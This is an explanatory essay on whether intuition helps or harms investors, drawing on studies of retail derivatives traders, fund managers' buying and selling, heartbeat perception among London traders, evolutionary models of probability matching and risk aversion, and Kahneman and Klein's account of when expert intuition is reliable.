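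Of the people who traded in all five years, 0.5 per cent made a profit every year. Luck alone would produce far fewer, because if one trader in ten profits each year and the years are independent, only one in 100,000 will profit five years in a row. A few people may have skill, or a strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally loses a lot. According to TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26*, the companion study relied mainly on a random sample of 5,000 traders, so the 0.5 per cent may be only a handful of people.

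Baid also points out that large losses did not make people stop trading. Of the traders who had lost more than ₹1 million over three years, 88 per cent continued, the same share as among those who had gained more than ₹1 million. Only about 54 per cent of those with a gain or loss below ₹100,000 continued. In Baid's view, the big winners think they are good at trading, and the big losers can't bear to make their losses final. A simpler explanation is that people with very large gains or losses probably trade a lot, and people who trade a lot are less likely to stop. More than 95 per cent of the big losers who continued lost money again.

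The popularity of options is better evidence of an intuitive mistake. In the companion study, 93 per cent of the traders only ever bought options. Baid compares a cheap option to a lottery ticket, with a small, known price and a large, vivid prize, and argues that people overpay because they give small probabilities too much weight. This is consistent with Hertwig and Erev's account of how people respond to odds they have read. Overpaying would also explain why private traders lost money on options in almost every quarter, whether the market rose or fell. Still, buyers can't read an option's true odds anywhere, and some may have chosen options deliberately because they could not afford larger trades.

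None of the trading studies measured how people made their decisions. A trader may act on a gut feeling, a friend's tip or a rule for reading price charts, and account records don't show which. To find out whether intuition caused the losses, researchers would have to ask the traders Butler and colleagues' question and compare their answers with their returns. The Italian bank customers are a poor substitute for these traders because they traded so little. Before the crash, a typical customer sold shares in about one month out of 18, so the losses of people who trade options every week are little guide to an intuitive saver's returns.

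## Professional investors: buying, selling and gut feeling

Intuitive investors differ from careful ones in many ways besides how they make decisions, so comparing the two groups reveals little about intuition itself. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) largely avoids this problem by comparing two decisions that the same professional fund managers make regularly. They research their purchases at length but seem to decide quickly what to sell.

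The data cover 783 share portfolios and 4.4 million trades between January 2000 and March 2016. The portfolios were worth $573 million each on average, and most belonged to pension funds and similar clients. The average portfolio held shares in about 78 companies, typically for more than a year. Most managers chose companies by studying accounts, talking to executives and forming an opinion. The managers were unusually successful, as the average portfolio beat the index its client compared it with by about 2.6 per cent a year.

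### The random-sale comparison

Selling a share can be a good decision even if its price later rises, because the manager's other shares may rise even more. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues therefore compared each sale with what would have happened if the manager had sold a different holding, picked at random.

Suppose a manager owns five shares and sells $10,000 worth of one. Over the next year that share returns 11 per cent, and the other four return 2, 6, 10 and 14 per cent. Selling one of those four at random would have given up 8 per cent on average, so the manager's choice cost 3 percentage points, or $300. If the other four had returned 15 per cent on average, the same sale would have been good.

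The researchers judged purchases by comparing them with what would have happened if the manager had put the money into a random existing holding. In both comparisons they adjusted for common risks, such as movements in the whole market.

Over the following year, the managers' purchases did 116 basis points (1.16 percentage points) better than the random alternative, while their sales did 80 basis points worse than random selling. For every $10,000 of shares they sold, the managers ended up about $80 worse off than if they had sold a randomly chosen holding. With standard errors of 24 and 20 basis points, neither result is likely to be due to chance. Ten other calculations, including ones that left out the smallest companies or the first week after each trade, put purchases between 46 and 145 basis points ahead and sales between 49 and 104 behind.

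Selling one holding at random gives the same result, on average, as selling an equal amount of every holding. A rule about as crude as 1/N would therefore have beaten these professionals' selling decisions, but not their buying decisions.

### What the managers sold

The managers tended to sell shares whose recent returns stood out. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues ranked each manager's holdings by their recent returns compared with the index. In a typical portfolio, the top and bottom 5 per cent each contain about four shares. Managers were over 50 per cent more likely to sell one of these than a share in the middle of the ranking. Past returns had little effect on what they bought.

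News can't fully explain why managers were more likely to sell their best and worst performers. A company with an extreme return has often had important news, which could be a good reason to sell. But when several managers owned the same share on the same day, those for whom it was among the best or worst performers in their portfolio were more likely to sell it. Tax doesn't explain it either, because almost all the portfolios were exempt.

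The researchers suggest that managers choose what to sell in two steps. They first notice shares with extreme returns, because trading screens display these prominently, and then sell the ones they have least confidence in. These are often small holdings that a manager once thought promising but never built up, and the original idea may still be good.

The table shows how different kinds of sale performed over the following year. "Neglected" holdings are small ones that also had little weight in the portfolio compared with the index.

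| Sales | Result compared with random selling (basis points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | −80 | 20 |
| Neglected holdings | −162 | 96 |
| Holdings the manager favoured most | −35 | 56 |
| Weeks when the manager sold the most extreme performers | −220 | 47 |
| Weeks when the manager sold the fewest extreme performers | −28 | 33 |
| Weeks when the portfolio was furthest behind its index | −195 | 56 |
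| Weeks when the portfolio was furthest ahead of its index | +6 | 43 |

The best evidence that the habit is costly comes from comparing weeks. A manager's sales did far worse than random selling in weeks when a large share of them were extreme performers, and about as well in weeks when few were. The result for sales of neglected holdings is less certain over a full year, but after three months they were 96 points behind, with a standard error of 32.

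### Attention or ability?

The managers sold badly in some weeks and adequately in others, whereas a permanent lack of skill would presumably make them sell badly all the time. Those who sold extreme performers more often than their colleagues also did not have worse results from selling overall, so the difference does not seem to come from such a lack of skill. The largest fifth of sales did no worse than random selling, perhaps because managers think harder about large trades.

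In interviews, managers described selling mainly as a way to pay for their next purchase. One called it "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea".

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues tested the attention explanation more directly using the days when companies announce their earnings. Managers know these dates in advance and have good reason to study the results, even for companies they might otherwise ignore. When they sold a company's shares on its announcement day, they did 79 basis points better than random selling, though this estimate is imprecise, and 154 basis points better than when they sold on other days. The researchers expected no improvement in purchases, because managers already pay close attention to what they buy, and they found none.

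This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 154-point gap has a standard error of 80 points, so it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap after nine months is clearer, at 205 points with a standard error of 77. Purchases did 32 points worse on announcement days, but the standard error is 102, so the true effect could be an improvement as large as the one for sales. Sales improved by 186 points more than purchases, but the standard error of that difference is about 130 if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

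Announcement days also bring new information, so a manager who sells after bad results may do well because of that information, without having thought any harder than usual.

The contrast between weeks could have another cause. In a market panic, a manager might sell the worst performers just before they recover, whether the decision took five minutes or five days. The researchers accept that they can't rule out other things that change from week to week. They also had no prices from within each day, so they may have missed some profits from selling at a good moment.

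Nobody timed the managers, so the "fast" in the paper's title is an inference. Selling extreme performers is a heuristic, but a manager might follow it deliberately, for example to stop one successful share from dominating the portfolio. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues reply that managers were much more likely to sell a share in the top 5 per cent than one in the next 5 per cent, although the two probably carry similar risks. This makes deliberate risk control a less likely explanation. Still, the study mostly compares more effort with less, and managers can use intuition even when they put in effort. For example, a manager might spend weeks researching a company and then buy its shares because the chief executive seemed trustworthy.

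If inattention is the problem, highly paid professionals may have missed it because bad sales are harder to see than bad purchases. Everyone can see how a share performs while it is in the portfolio, but it disappears from view once the manager sells it. Standard reports to clients also reveal bad purchases much better than bad sales. The losses from selling take time to appear too, and after one month the managers' sales looked no worse than random ones.

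### Traders who could count their heartbeats

Other research suggests that gut feelings can help professionals make money. Traders often say that a good trade feels right. In *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016) tested whether bodily signals contribute to this feeling. The idea comes partly from Bechara's card game, in which healthy players showed signs of stress before choosing from a bad deck. If the body gives similar warnings about bad trades, people who sense their bodies well should trade better.

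The study involved 18 men at a London hedge fund who traded futures, holding them for between a few seconds and a few hours. Each kept a share of his own trading profits. A successful trader could earn more than £10 million a year, and an unprofitable one soon had to leave.

The traders sat still and counted their heartbeats over periods of 25 to 50 seconds, without feeling for a pulse, while a device recorded the true number. Their score was

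(1 − difference between the two counts / average of the two counts) × 100

Traders scored an average of 78 for counting their own heartbeats, compared with 67 for 48 other men of similar age, mostly students. A trader whose heart beats 50 times and who counts 40 would score 78, because the difference of 10 is 22% of 45, the average of the two counts.

Traders with higher scores made more money. Among the 16 traders analysed, the scores accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in average daily profit over the previous year. Kandasamy and colleagues left out a manager with no trading account of his own and one trader whose profits were far higher than everyone else's. When they ranked traders by profit instead, so that they could include the very successful trader, the figure was 22 per cent.

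More experienced traders also had higher scores. The average was 69 for the five men with up to four years' experience, 76 for the five with five to eight, and 85 for the eight with more than eight. Kandasamy and colleagues think the market gradually removes traders who are bad at sensing their bodies. The scores of more experienced traders varied less, as this explanation implies.

### How much the heartbeat study can show

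With only 16 people, the strength of the link is very uncertain. The figure of 27 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, but by a standard calculation the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.81. Heartbeat counting could therefore be anything from almost useless to remarkably good for predicting profits.

The word "survival" in the title is also misleading, because the researchers measured everyone once and did not track who left. Traders might instead get better at the test with experience, or successful ones might have more time to exercise and become more aware of their heartbeats as they get fitter. Kandasamy and colleagues consider the fitness explanation credible but less likely, because the scores still predicted profit and experience after they adjusted for heart rate and similar measurements. But they had those measurements for only 14 traders, which is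 very few for separating several possible causes.

The heartbeat-counting test may not measure how well people sense their heartbeats. Dolan (2026), in *Popular psychology task fails to link heartbeat perception with anxiety and depression*, reports that people can do well by guessing their heart rate or counting seconds. Someone who feels nothing and counts one beat per second for 45 seconds scores 100 if their heart beats 60 times a minute. If it beats 80 times a minute, the true count is 60 and they score 71. People with slower hearts could therefore score higher without sensing their heartbeats any better, and Kandasamy and colleagues did find higher scores among traders with slower hearts. When researchers tell people to count only the beats they are sure they feel, scores tend to fall by half.

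Dolan describes a review of 78 experiments that used the same test to study anxiety, depression and difficulty in recognising one's emotions. None of the experiments had enough participants to reliably detect effects as small as those the review found. The review did not cover trading, but it gives a reason not to rely on small studies that use this test.

Kandasamy and colleagues also tested the traders by playing them series of tones and asking whether each series was in time with their heartbeats. Scores on this test did not predict profit or experience, and did not correlate with the counting scores. Similarly, *Exploring the role of interoception in anxious traits and symptoms* found almost no correlation between the two kinds of test among 103 people, so they do not seem to measure a single ability to sense one's heart. The tone test has the better reputation, and Rominger, Graßmann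 and colleagues (2021) chose it for *Does contingent biofeedback improve cardiac interoception?* because of criticism of the counting test.

Nobody seems to have repeated the London study with another group of traders. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* concedes that the link between sensing one's heartbeat accurately and trading successfully could, on its own, have been a fluke. The review finds the link credible because the anterior insula, a brain area involved in tracking financial risk, tends to be larger in people who sense their heartbeats accurately. This makes the explanation more plausible, but it is not further evidence from traders.

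### Signals before and after a trade

Some researchers measure the body directly instead of asking people to sense it. Hamelin and Bonelli (2022), in *Traders’ Anticipatory Feelings and Traders’ Profitability*, recorded changes in the skin of 27 traders as they played a guessing game. The traders' skin reacted differently before right and wrong guesses, and those with a larger difference were more profitable. The study was small and exploratory, and the game lacked most of the complications of a real market.

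*Emotional Engagement and Trading Performance* describes a larger experiment, in which 128 students traded in groups of eight. They bought and sold a share that paid 15 random dividends, averaging 50 cents each in experimental money, and then became worthless. The share was therefore worth $7.50 on average at the start and lost 50 cents in value with each dividend. The students knew this, but in most groups they still paid well above the share's true value before prices collapsed.

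The researchers recorded heart rates throughout. Students earned more if changes in their heart rate helped to predict how far the price in their next order would be above or below the share's true value. They earned less if their heart rate reacted to changes in the number of shares they owned. Earnings therefore seemed to be related to whether an emotion came before an order or after a trade.

These results come from the ten sessions that began with three minutes of soothing water sounds, which the researchers used to make changes in heart rate easier to detect. When they added six sessions without the sounds, the benefit of anticipation was no longer statistically significant, and the harm from reaction was barely significant. The researchers had expected the extra sessions to add noise, but a useful gut feeling ought to help people without this preparation too.

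The experiment also did not test whether the students were aware of their heart rates or acted on them. The researchers suggest that a change in heart rate before an order could be a sign of thinking. If so, the successful students may have done well because they thought ahead, rather than because their heart rates guided them.

### Good and bad judgement in the same market

The fund managers bought shares well but sold them badly, although they had no exact odds in either case. Ambiguity alone therefore does not determine how well a professional chooses. The managers' success at buying does not show that intuition works either, because they usually did a lot of research first. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein doubt that stock-pickers can develop reliable intuitions at all.

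The London traders often had to decide within a second and usually learned the result the same day, whereas a fund manager's bad sale took months to become costly. Of these professionals, the London traders seem the most likely to benefit from gut feelings. But the day traders in Brazil and Taiwan also got quick results, and most of them lost money.

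## Whether evolution explains investors' mistakes

Private traders kept going after heavy losses, and fund managers who researched their purchases carefully were careless about what they sold. One possible explanation is evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that helped in the environment where it evolved does harm in a new one. In Naked Capitalism's *It Takes a Theory to Beat a Theory* (2017), Andrew Lo compares investors to a great white shark on a beach. After 400 million years of adaptation, the shark swims superbly, but its movements look silly on sand. Lo thinks some financial behaviour looks irrational for the same reason.

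The comparison is most convincing for panic, because a false alarm can harm an investor far more than a walker in the forest. Humans have had almost no time to evolve in response to this difference. The first share market opened in Amsterdam about 400 years ago, or some 16 generations, and most people's ancestors never traded there.

In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Lo (2004) offers his broader theory of the same name as a compromise between economists who think prices rationally reflect all available information and critics who think fear and greed drive them. Under this theory, investors adapt to their surroundings, so a market can be efficient when many people compete in it and much less efficient when conditions change. According to MIT News, Lo describes investors' behaviour as potentially "maladaptive" instead of simply rational or irrational.

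The theory covers learning within a lifetime as well as evolution, which makes it more realistic but harder to test. We can use it to explain why investors stop making a mistake, because they have adapted, or why they keep making it, because they have not yet had time to adapt.

### Investors who bought what others avoided

Ambiguity aversion could be another case of mismatch. Zeckhauser (2006), in *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable*, tells investors that marking an asset down for ambiguity is a natural tendency they should overcome, like overeating. He leaves out the evolutionary explanation for overeating, which is that people who ate all they could when food was plentiful were better prepared for famine. The same appetite is unhealthy when cheap food is always available. If ambiguity aversion is similar, investors who control it should be able to buy good assets cheaply while others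 stay away.

Zeckhauser's first example is the economist David Ricardo, who bought British government bonds four days before the Battle of Waterloo. Ricardo was no military expert and could not calculate the odds that Napoleon would lose. But he knew the seller was eager and few others were bidding. He reportedly made £1 million, about half his fortune at death.

The investor Warren Buffett did something similar in 1996, when he sold the California Earthquake Authority the full $1 billion of cover it wanted against a very large earthquake. The Authority had offered to pay five times the estimated average cost of the claims, but New York's financial firms refused. Zeckhauser heard about the offer at a conference and tried to raise the money from people at his dinner table, but raised only about $100,000.

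Buffett said that he did not know the true odds and that computer models would not help. He hardly needed to know the odds, because at that price he would break even if the risk were five times the estimate. In 2006 he sold hurricane insurance, sometimes charging half the maximum payout. An insurer who charges $50 million for a policy that pays either $100 million or nothing makes money on average as long as the chance of a claim is below 50 per cent. Like the walker who runs from a noise, Buffett could act without knowing the odds because all the plausible odds were on the same side of the threshold.

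He could also afford to lose. His company estimated its worst after-tax loss from a huge catastrophe at about $600 million, less than 3 per cent of its book value. A homeowner who sold earthquake cover to the neighbours at the same generous price could lose everything in a single earthquake.

These stories are weak evidence that ambiguity aversion is generally a mistake, since people rarely write about speculators who bet on the wrong side of a battle. Zeckhauser admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He also suggested that investors consider the Russian gas company Gazprom in January 2006, when its shares cost 33.60. The shares passed 60 in the spring of 2008 and then collapsed.

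### A lineage that always makes the better choice

Zeckhauser gives no evidence that ambiguity aversion evolved. Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo have worked out in detail how natural selection could favour a different habit, probability matching, even though it loses money.

Suppose a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time and a player earns $1 for each correct guess. Someone who always guesses heads earns $75 from 100 flips on average. Many people instead guess heads about 75 per cent of the time and tails the rest. They are right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and earn $62.50 on average.

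*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) describes animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In 75 per cent of generations it is sunny, and each animal in the valley has three offspring while those on the plateau have none. In the other 25 per cent, rain floods the valley and only the animals on the plateau have offspring, again three each. Every animal nests once and then dies. Its offspring inherit its probability of choosing the valley, f.

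In a large lineage, a fraction f of the members will nest in the valley. The lineage therefore multiplies by 3f in a sunny generation and by 3(1 − f) in a rainy one. Over a long period, 75 per cent of generations are sunny, so the average log growth per generation is

g(f) = 0.75 ln(3f) + 0.25 ln(3(1 − f))

As for the bettor with the biased coin, growth is fastest where the slope is zero, which means

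0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f)

or f = 0.75. The lineage that grows fastest is the one whose members choose the valley exactly as often as the sun shines.

| Members nesting in the valley | Growth factor in sun | Growth factor in rain | Average growth factor | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 71% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 56% |
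| 100% | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | dies out |

A lineage that always chooses the valley has the highest average number of offspring, but the first rainy generation wipes it out, so it has only a 5.6 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, such a lineage grew from 10 animals to 15.9 million in 13 generations and died out in the fourteenth.

The lineage with f = 0.75 reached 174 million after 25 generations, partly by luck. Judging from the figures, each lineage had its own weather, and this one had rain in only about three generations, when six would be normal. The formula gives a more typical size of about 6.6 million.

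### Why shared luck matters

Matching wins here only because the weather is the same for every nest. Suppose instead that each nest has its own weather, still with a 75 per cent chance of sun. In a large lineage the good and bad luck now average out within each generation, and the lineage multiplies by

3 × (0.75f + 0.25(1 − f)) = 0.75 + 1.5f

This rises steadily with f, so the best policy is always to choose the valley. A lineage that does so multiplies by 2.25 per generation, compared with 1.875 for the matching one, and after 25 generations it is about 95 times as large. It is also unlikely to die out, because even with ten animals, the chance that all ten nests flood is about one in a million. Brennan and Lo (2011) prove more generally in *The Origin of Behavior* that when luck is independent, natural selection favours whatever is best for the individual on average.

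A person guessing coin flips is in the same position as an animal deciding where to nest. Guessing tails a quarter of the time might help a lineage survive a disaster that hits everyone who chose heads, but it only makes the guesser wrong more often.

An investor has even less reason to match, because money, unlike a nest, can be divided. Suppose that in 75 per cent of years one share triples and another becomes worthless, and that in the other years the reverse happens. An investor who puts 75 per cent of the money in the first share and 25 per cent in the second every year gets the same long-run growth as the lineage, 71 per cent. An investor who puts everything in one share each year, choosing the first at random three times in four, is copying a single animal. This investor picks the wrong share in 37.5 per cent of years, and loses everything the first time it happens.

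### Guessing film stars for money

The model also predicts when people should not match. If a wrong choice still produces some offspring, a lineage can survive bad years without spreading its bets. Suppose one choice is right in 70 per cent of generations, and that a right choice produces two offspring and a wrong one produces one. Average log growth is then

0.7 ln(1 + f) + 0.3 ln(2 − f)

which is still rising at f = 1, so every member should take the better choice. If a wrong choice produced none, 70 per cent of them should.

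Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, turned this into an experiment. They recruited 82 people and analysed the guesses of the 75 who seemed to be paying attention. Each person guessed 200 times whether a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt would appear next. One of the two appeared 70 per cent of the time, which participants had to discover for themselves. Some people earned two virtual dollars (worth five cents each) for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, while others earned two for a right guess and one for a wrong one.

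As the model predicts, people who earned nothing for wrong guesses chose the more common picture less often (p = 0.02), though neither group behaved exactly as predicted. The difference is surprising because a wrong guess cost these people twice as much as it cost the others, which should have given them more reason to choose the more common picture.

An ancient instinct probably did not produce the difference. The difference was clear among the roughly three-quarters of participants who said they had used a strategy, and absent among the 17 who said they hadn't. An instinct should not need a strategy, although 17 people are too few to settle the matter. People who had studied probability and people who thought they had found a pattern also switched between the pictures more. The pictures were random, but one participant thought the ratio of Jolie to Pitt rose to about 7 to 1, fell to 1 to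 1 and then rose again.

Another problem is that the stakes were small. Brennan and Lo wrote in 2011 that their model does not cover choices too small to affect reproduction, and the participants took home about $20. Lo and colleagues reply that people may apply preferences formed under shared risks to situations where the risks are separate, because they can't easily tell the two apart. That is possible, but the theory did not predict matching for small stakes, so this explains it only after the fact.

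### Simulated populations that avoid risk

Natural selection can also produce risk aversion when individuals' outcomes are independent, provided the population is small. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) simulated individuals who each inherit a preferred gamble and play it once. A gamble that succeeds with probability q yields 1/q if it succeeds, so a sure thing yields 1, a one-in-ten chance yields 10, and every gamble yields 1 on average. The payoff determines how many offspring an individual is likely to have.

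If selection favoured neither safer nor riskier gambles, the average q would settle at 0.5. In populations of 100 it averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, so selection clearly favoured safer gambles, but in populations of 5,000 or 10,000 it favoured them little or not at all. If ten individuals all take the one-in-ten gamble, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them wins and their strategy disappears, while with 1,000 individuals there is practically no chance of that.

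The human population was rarely as small as 100, but people may have lived in groups of about 150 for much of their history. Hintze and colleagues therefore divided a population of 16,384 into 128 groups of 128. Risk aversion evolved again, even when half of each group moved to other groups every generation.

It evolved only when the gamble was rare and had a large effect on reproduction. Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, reach a similar conclusion from a model with shared risk and an infinite population. They write an individual's success as

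(1 − w) + w × reward

where w measures how much the choice matters. Take a safe reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 0.2 or 2.2 with equal probability. If w is 0.9, the gamble leaves the individual with 0.28 or 2.08. Two generations with one result of each kind multiply a lineage by 0.58, so the safe reward is better. If w is 0.1, the results are 0.92 and 1.12, which multiply to 1.03, and the gamble is better.

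These models could explain why people are careful with their life savings. They are less helpful in explaining why the Dutch investors disliked unknown odds even when the prize was €15. They also contain no ambiguity, since the odds never change and no option has odds that are harder to judge than another's.

Selection may even favour differences in people's willingness to take risks. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, consider a choice between one offspring for certain and a gamble that gives everyone who takes it either 4 or 0.25 offspring, with equal probability. The population stays the same size if everyone takes the safe option, and also in the long run if everyone gambles, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. If half of them gamble, the population multiplies by either 2.5 or 0.625 each generation, which gives long-run growth of 25 per cent per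 generation. A mixture of cautious and bold people would produce this result without anyone choosing at random. But in the best mixture nobody likes risk for its own sake, so the model can't explain why people buy lottery tickets when they know they will lose money on average.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

Traders with mounting losses often double their bets, a mistake that fits an evolutionary account rather well. Brennan and Lo say it is common among beginners and connect it with a minimum needed to reproduce. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food to breed and can have either 6 units for certain or an even chance of 12 or nothing. The average is 6 in both cases, but only the gamble gives it any chance of offspring. An animal that already has plenty gains little from more food and should play safe.

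For two decades, business students at MIT tended to make the same pair of hypothetical choices. Most preferred a certain $240,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $1 million. Nearly all preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1 million to a certain loss of $750,000. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240,000 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760,000. The two options they rejected would together have given the same chances of gaining $250,000 and losing $750,000, which is $10,000 better either way.

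A trader who doubles a losing bet is seldom close to starvation, so this could be a real evolutionary mismatch. But the students did not show the pattern when the sums were small, and a last gamble can still be reasonable today for someone facing bankruptcy. A person who can't repay $1 million may not care whether the debt grows to $2 million.

### What would count as evidence

All these models show how a habit could have evolved. The University of Basel's *From just-so stories to evidence* contrasts such "how-possibly" explanations with "how-actually" explanations, which require evidence that the process took place. Researchers need to show that the ancestral population lived in conditions where the trait would have helped. They also need evidence that individuals differed in the trait, that offspring inherited these differences, and that selection acted on them.

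Fear of snakes comes closer to this standard than any financial habit. Babies notice snakes unusually quickly by eight months old, before they could have learned to fear them. People react more readily to snakes and spiders than to guns and electrical sockets, which kill more people. Primates have brain circuits that respond faster to snakes than to faces. Lemurs, which evolved on Madagascar without venomous snakes, have poorer vision than primates that evolved alongside such snakes. Learning could not easily explain all of this.

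The Basel page describes the general preference for false alarms over misses as a pattern that selection tends to produce wherever one error is worse than the other, as in error management theory, and not as a single trait with its own history. Evidence about snakes therefore doesn't show that people inherited a habit of selling shares in a panic. That would require evidence that the same fear system drives the sales.

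Hintze and colleagues cite studies in which genes account for part of the differences in people's willingness to take risks. But heritable differences are only one requirement for an evolutionary explanation, and none of the models includes data on whether cautious people left more descendants.

Comparisons between species could help too, but the evidence on probability matching conflicts. Brennan and Lo list ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates among the animals that match, and take this as a sign of an ancient common origin. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, write that many species stick with the better option, while humans tend to match. If they are right, matching is unlikely to be a primitive habit that humans share with ants.

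Feher da Silva and Baldo's model is based on pattern-seeking, and simulates artificial animals that reproduced according to how well they predicted the next item in a repeating sequence. Looking for patterns helps when there are patterns to find, as with seasons and the movements of prey. Someone who keeps looking for patterns in a random series will sometimes guess the rarer outcome, and may end up matching without any inherited tendency to match. This fits the participants who thought they had worked out when Brad Pitt was due. It would still be a kind of mismatch, but the inherited trait would be curiosity about patterns, and the lineage's need to spread its bets would play no part.

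### Were known odds too rare to matter?

Mathematicians developed probability theory only in the last few centuries, so natural selection can hardly have shaped how people respond to written odds, such as those in a fund brochure. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that ambiguity aversion evolved as such.

It is less of a problem for Brennan and Lo. Their animals know nothing about the weather, and the lineage that matches it takes over because the others grow more slowly. Brennan and Lo point out that their results don't require a nervous system. The same kind of choice does have to recur for many generations with similar frequencies, but nobody has to be able to state them.

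A defender of evolved ambiguity aversion could similarly argue that our ancestors compared familiar places with unfamiliar ones. A valley where the family had found food for years was like an urn with known odds, while the odds in the next valley were unknown. This is plausible, and it agrees with the finding that Dutch investors saw less ambiguity in companies they knew. But it replaces a preference for known probabilities with a preference for the familiar, which people could also acquire from their own experience.

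### The same mistakes without an instinct

Zeckhauser explains ambiguity aversion without appealing to evolution. Like So8res, he thinks it may be a reasonable response to better-informed opponents. People who have bought a few bad second-hand cars could learn suspicion and carry it over to bets on an urn.

He gives a formula for when suspicion should win. For each dollar of the price, a buyer can expect to receive value of

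a × m × (p × s + 1 − p)

Here m is the asset's average value to the seller per dollar of the price, and a is how many times more it is worth to the buyer. The seller knows the asset's true value with probability p, and s is the fraction of the average value that remains if an informed seller is willing to sell.

Suppose a derelict shop costs $100,000 and is worth $90,000 to its owner on average, but a builder could make it worth twice as much. If the owner knows the building's faults, its being for sale halves its expected value to the builder, from $180,000 to $90,000. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that the owner knows, the expected value is $144,000. The builder should buy unless that chance is above 89 per cent, so someone who refuses every such deal is applying a sensible suspicion much too widely.

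People are not reliably suspicious, however. In a classroom game that Zeckhauser describes, an object is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, who knows the value, and 50% more to the buyer, who doesn't. Students typically bid $50 or $60. The owner accepts a bid of $60 only if the object is worth less than that to them, so an object sold at that price is worth on average $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. Any bid above zero loses money on average. If people had inherited or learned a general wariness of better-informed opponents, they ought to do better.

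Professionals may also avoid unclear odds because they fear blame. A fund manager who had joined Buffett in insuring California would have looked foolish after an earthquake, even though the price was excellent. This kind of ambiguity aversion comes from the job and might vanish if the manager were investing alone.

Herding can also arise without an instinct. Zeckhauser imagines 100 people deciding in turn whether to buy a house. Each has a private hint about whether prices will rise, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see what the earlier people did. If the first two buy, the third can reasonably conclude that both had hints that prices would rise, and should buy even with a hint that they will fall. The same is true of everyone after that. When prices are about to fall, the first two people will both have misleading hints 9 per cent of the time, and all 100 may then buy although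 about 70 of them have hints that prices will fall. Buyers who judged prices by what their neighbours had paid could similarly have produced the house purchases of 2007, which the PBS column blamed on a herding instinct.

Defenders of mismatch can reply that the capacity to learn, to copy others and to worry about blame also evolved. That is true, but it applies equally to good decisions and bad ones. To show that an old instinct is at fault, they need a mistake that persists when people have every opportunity to unlearn it. The Brazilian day traders are a possible example, since they did not improve over more than 300 days, but futures prices may have offered them very little to learn from. In that case, a newcomer with no instincts would have done just as badly.

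## What separates the cases where intuition does well from those where it does badly

Newness alone doesn't explain why intuition does badly with shares, because it can do well in other settings that natural selection has had almost no time to prepare people for. A strong chess player can see a good move at a glance, although the modern rules of chess are only about a century older than the first share market. An experienced nurse can sense that a baby is ill, although intensive care units for newborns are much more recent than either chess or share markets.

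Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, attribute the difference to what people have had the chance to learn. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, whereas Klein had studied experts whose quick decisions were often very good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their view, skilled intuition requires a high-validity environment, where the available cues reliably indicate what will happen. It also requires enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

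### Intuition as recognition

Simon (1992), whose definition Kahneman and Klein adopt, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information provides the answer. People recognise a friend in this way, though they could not describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

Chess masters have learned an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Simon points out that a master who plays many weaker opponents at once has hardly any time to analyse, but plays only a little worse than in a tournament. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which masters looked briefly at a board and then recalled where the pieces were. The masters did better than weaker players if the position came from a real game, but no better if the pieces were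 placed at random. This suggests that they had learned patterns that occur in real games, and did not simply have better memories.

Klein and his colleagues found that fire crew commanders usually thought of only one plan, rather than choosing between two as the researchers had expected. The commanders came up with this plan intuitively, then checked it deliberately by imagining carrying it out. They changed it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another plan only if they could not fix the first.

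The nurses worked with newborns in intensive care and could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, so the first group is less likely to have invented an explanation afterwards. But interviews about past cases are a poor way to measure accuracy, because a nurse will probably remember the baby who fell ill better than the ones she worried about needlessly.

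### Which professions develop skill

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that researchers disagreed about how skilled experts are partly because they had studied different kinds of task. Those who found flawed decisions had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found great skill had mostly studied experts on things that stay the same, such as physicists.

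According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Insurance analysts and stockbrokers both deal with money and uncertain outcomes, so neither money nor uncertainty can explain why stockbrokers do badly.

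Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that most experts have mixed abilities of this kind, and that people easily become overconfident when they move from a task they have mastered to one they have not.

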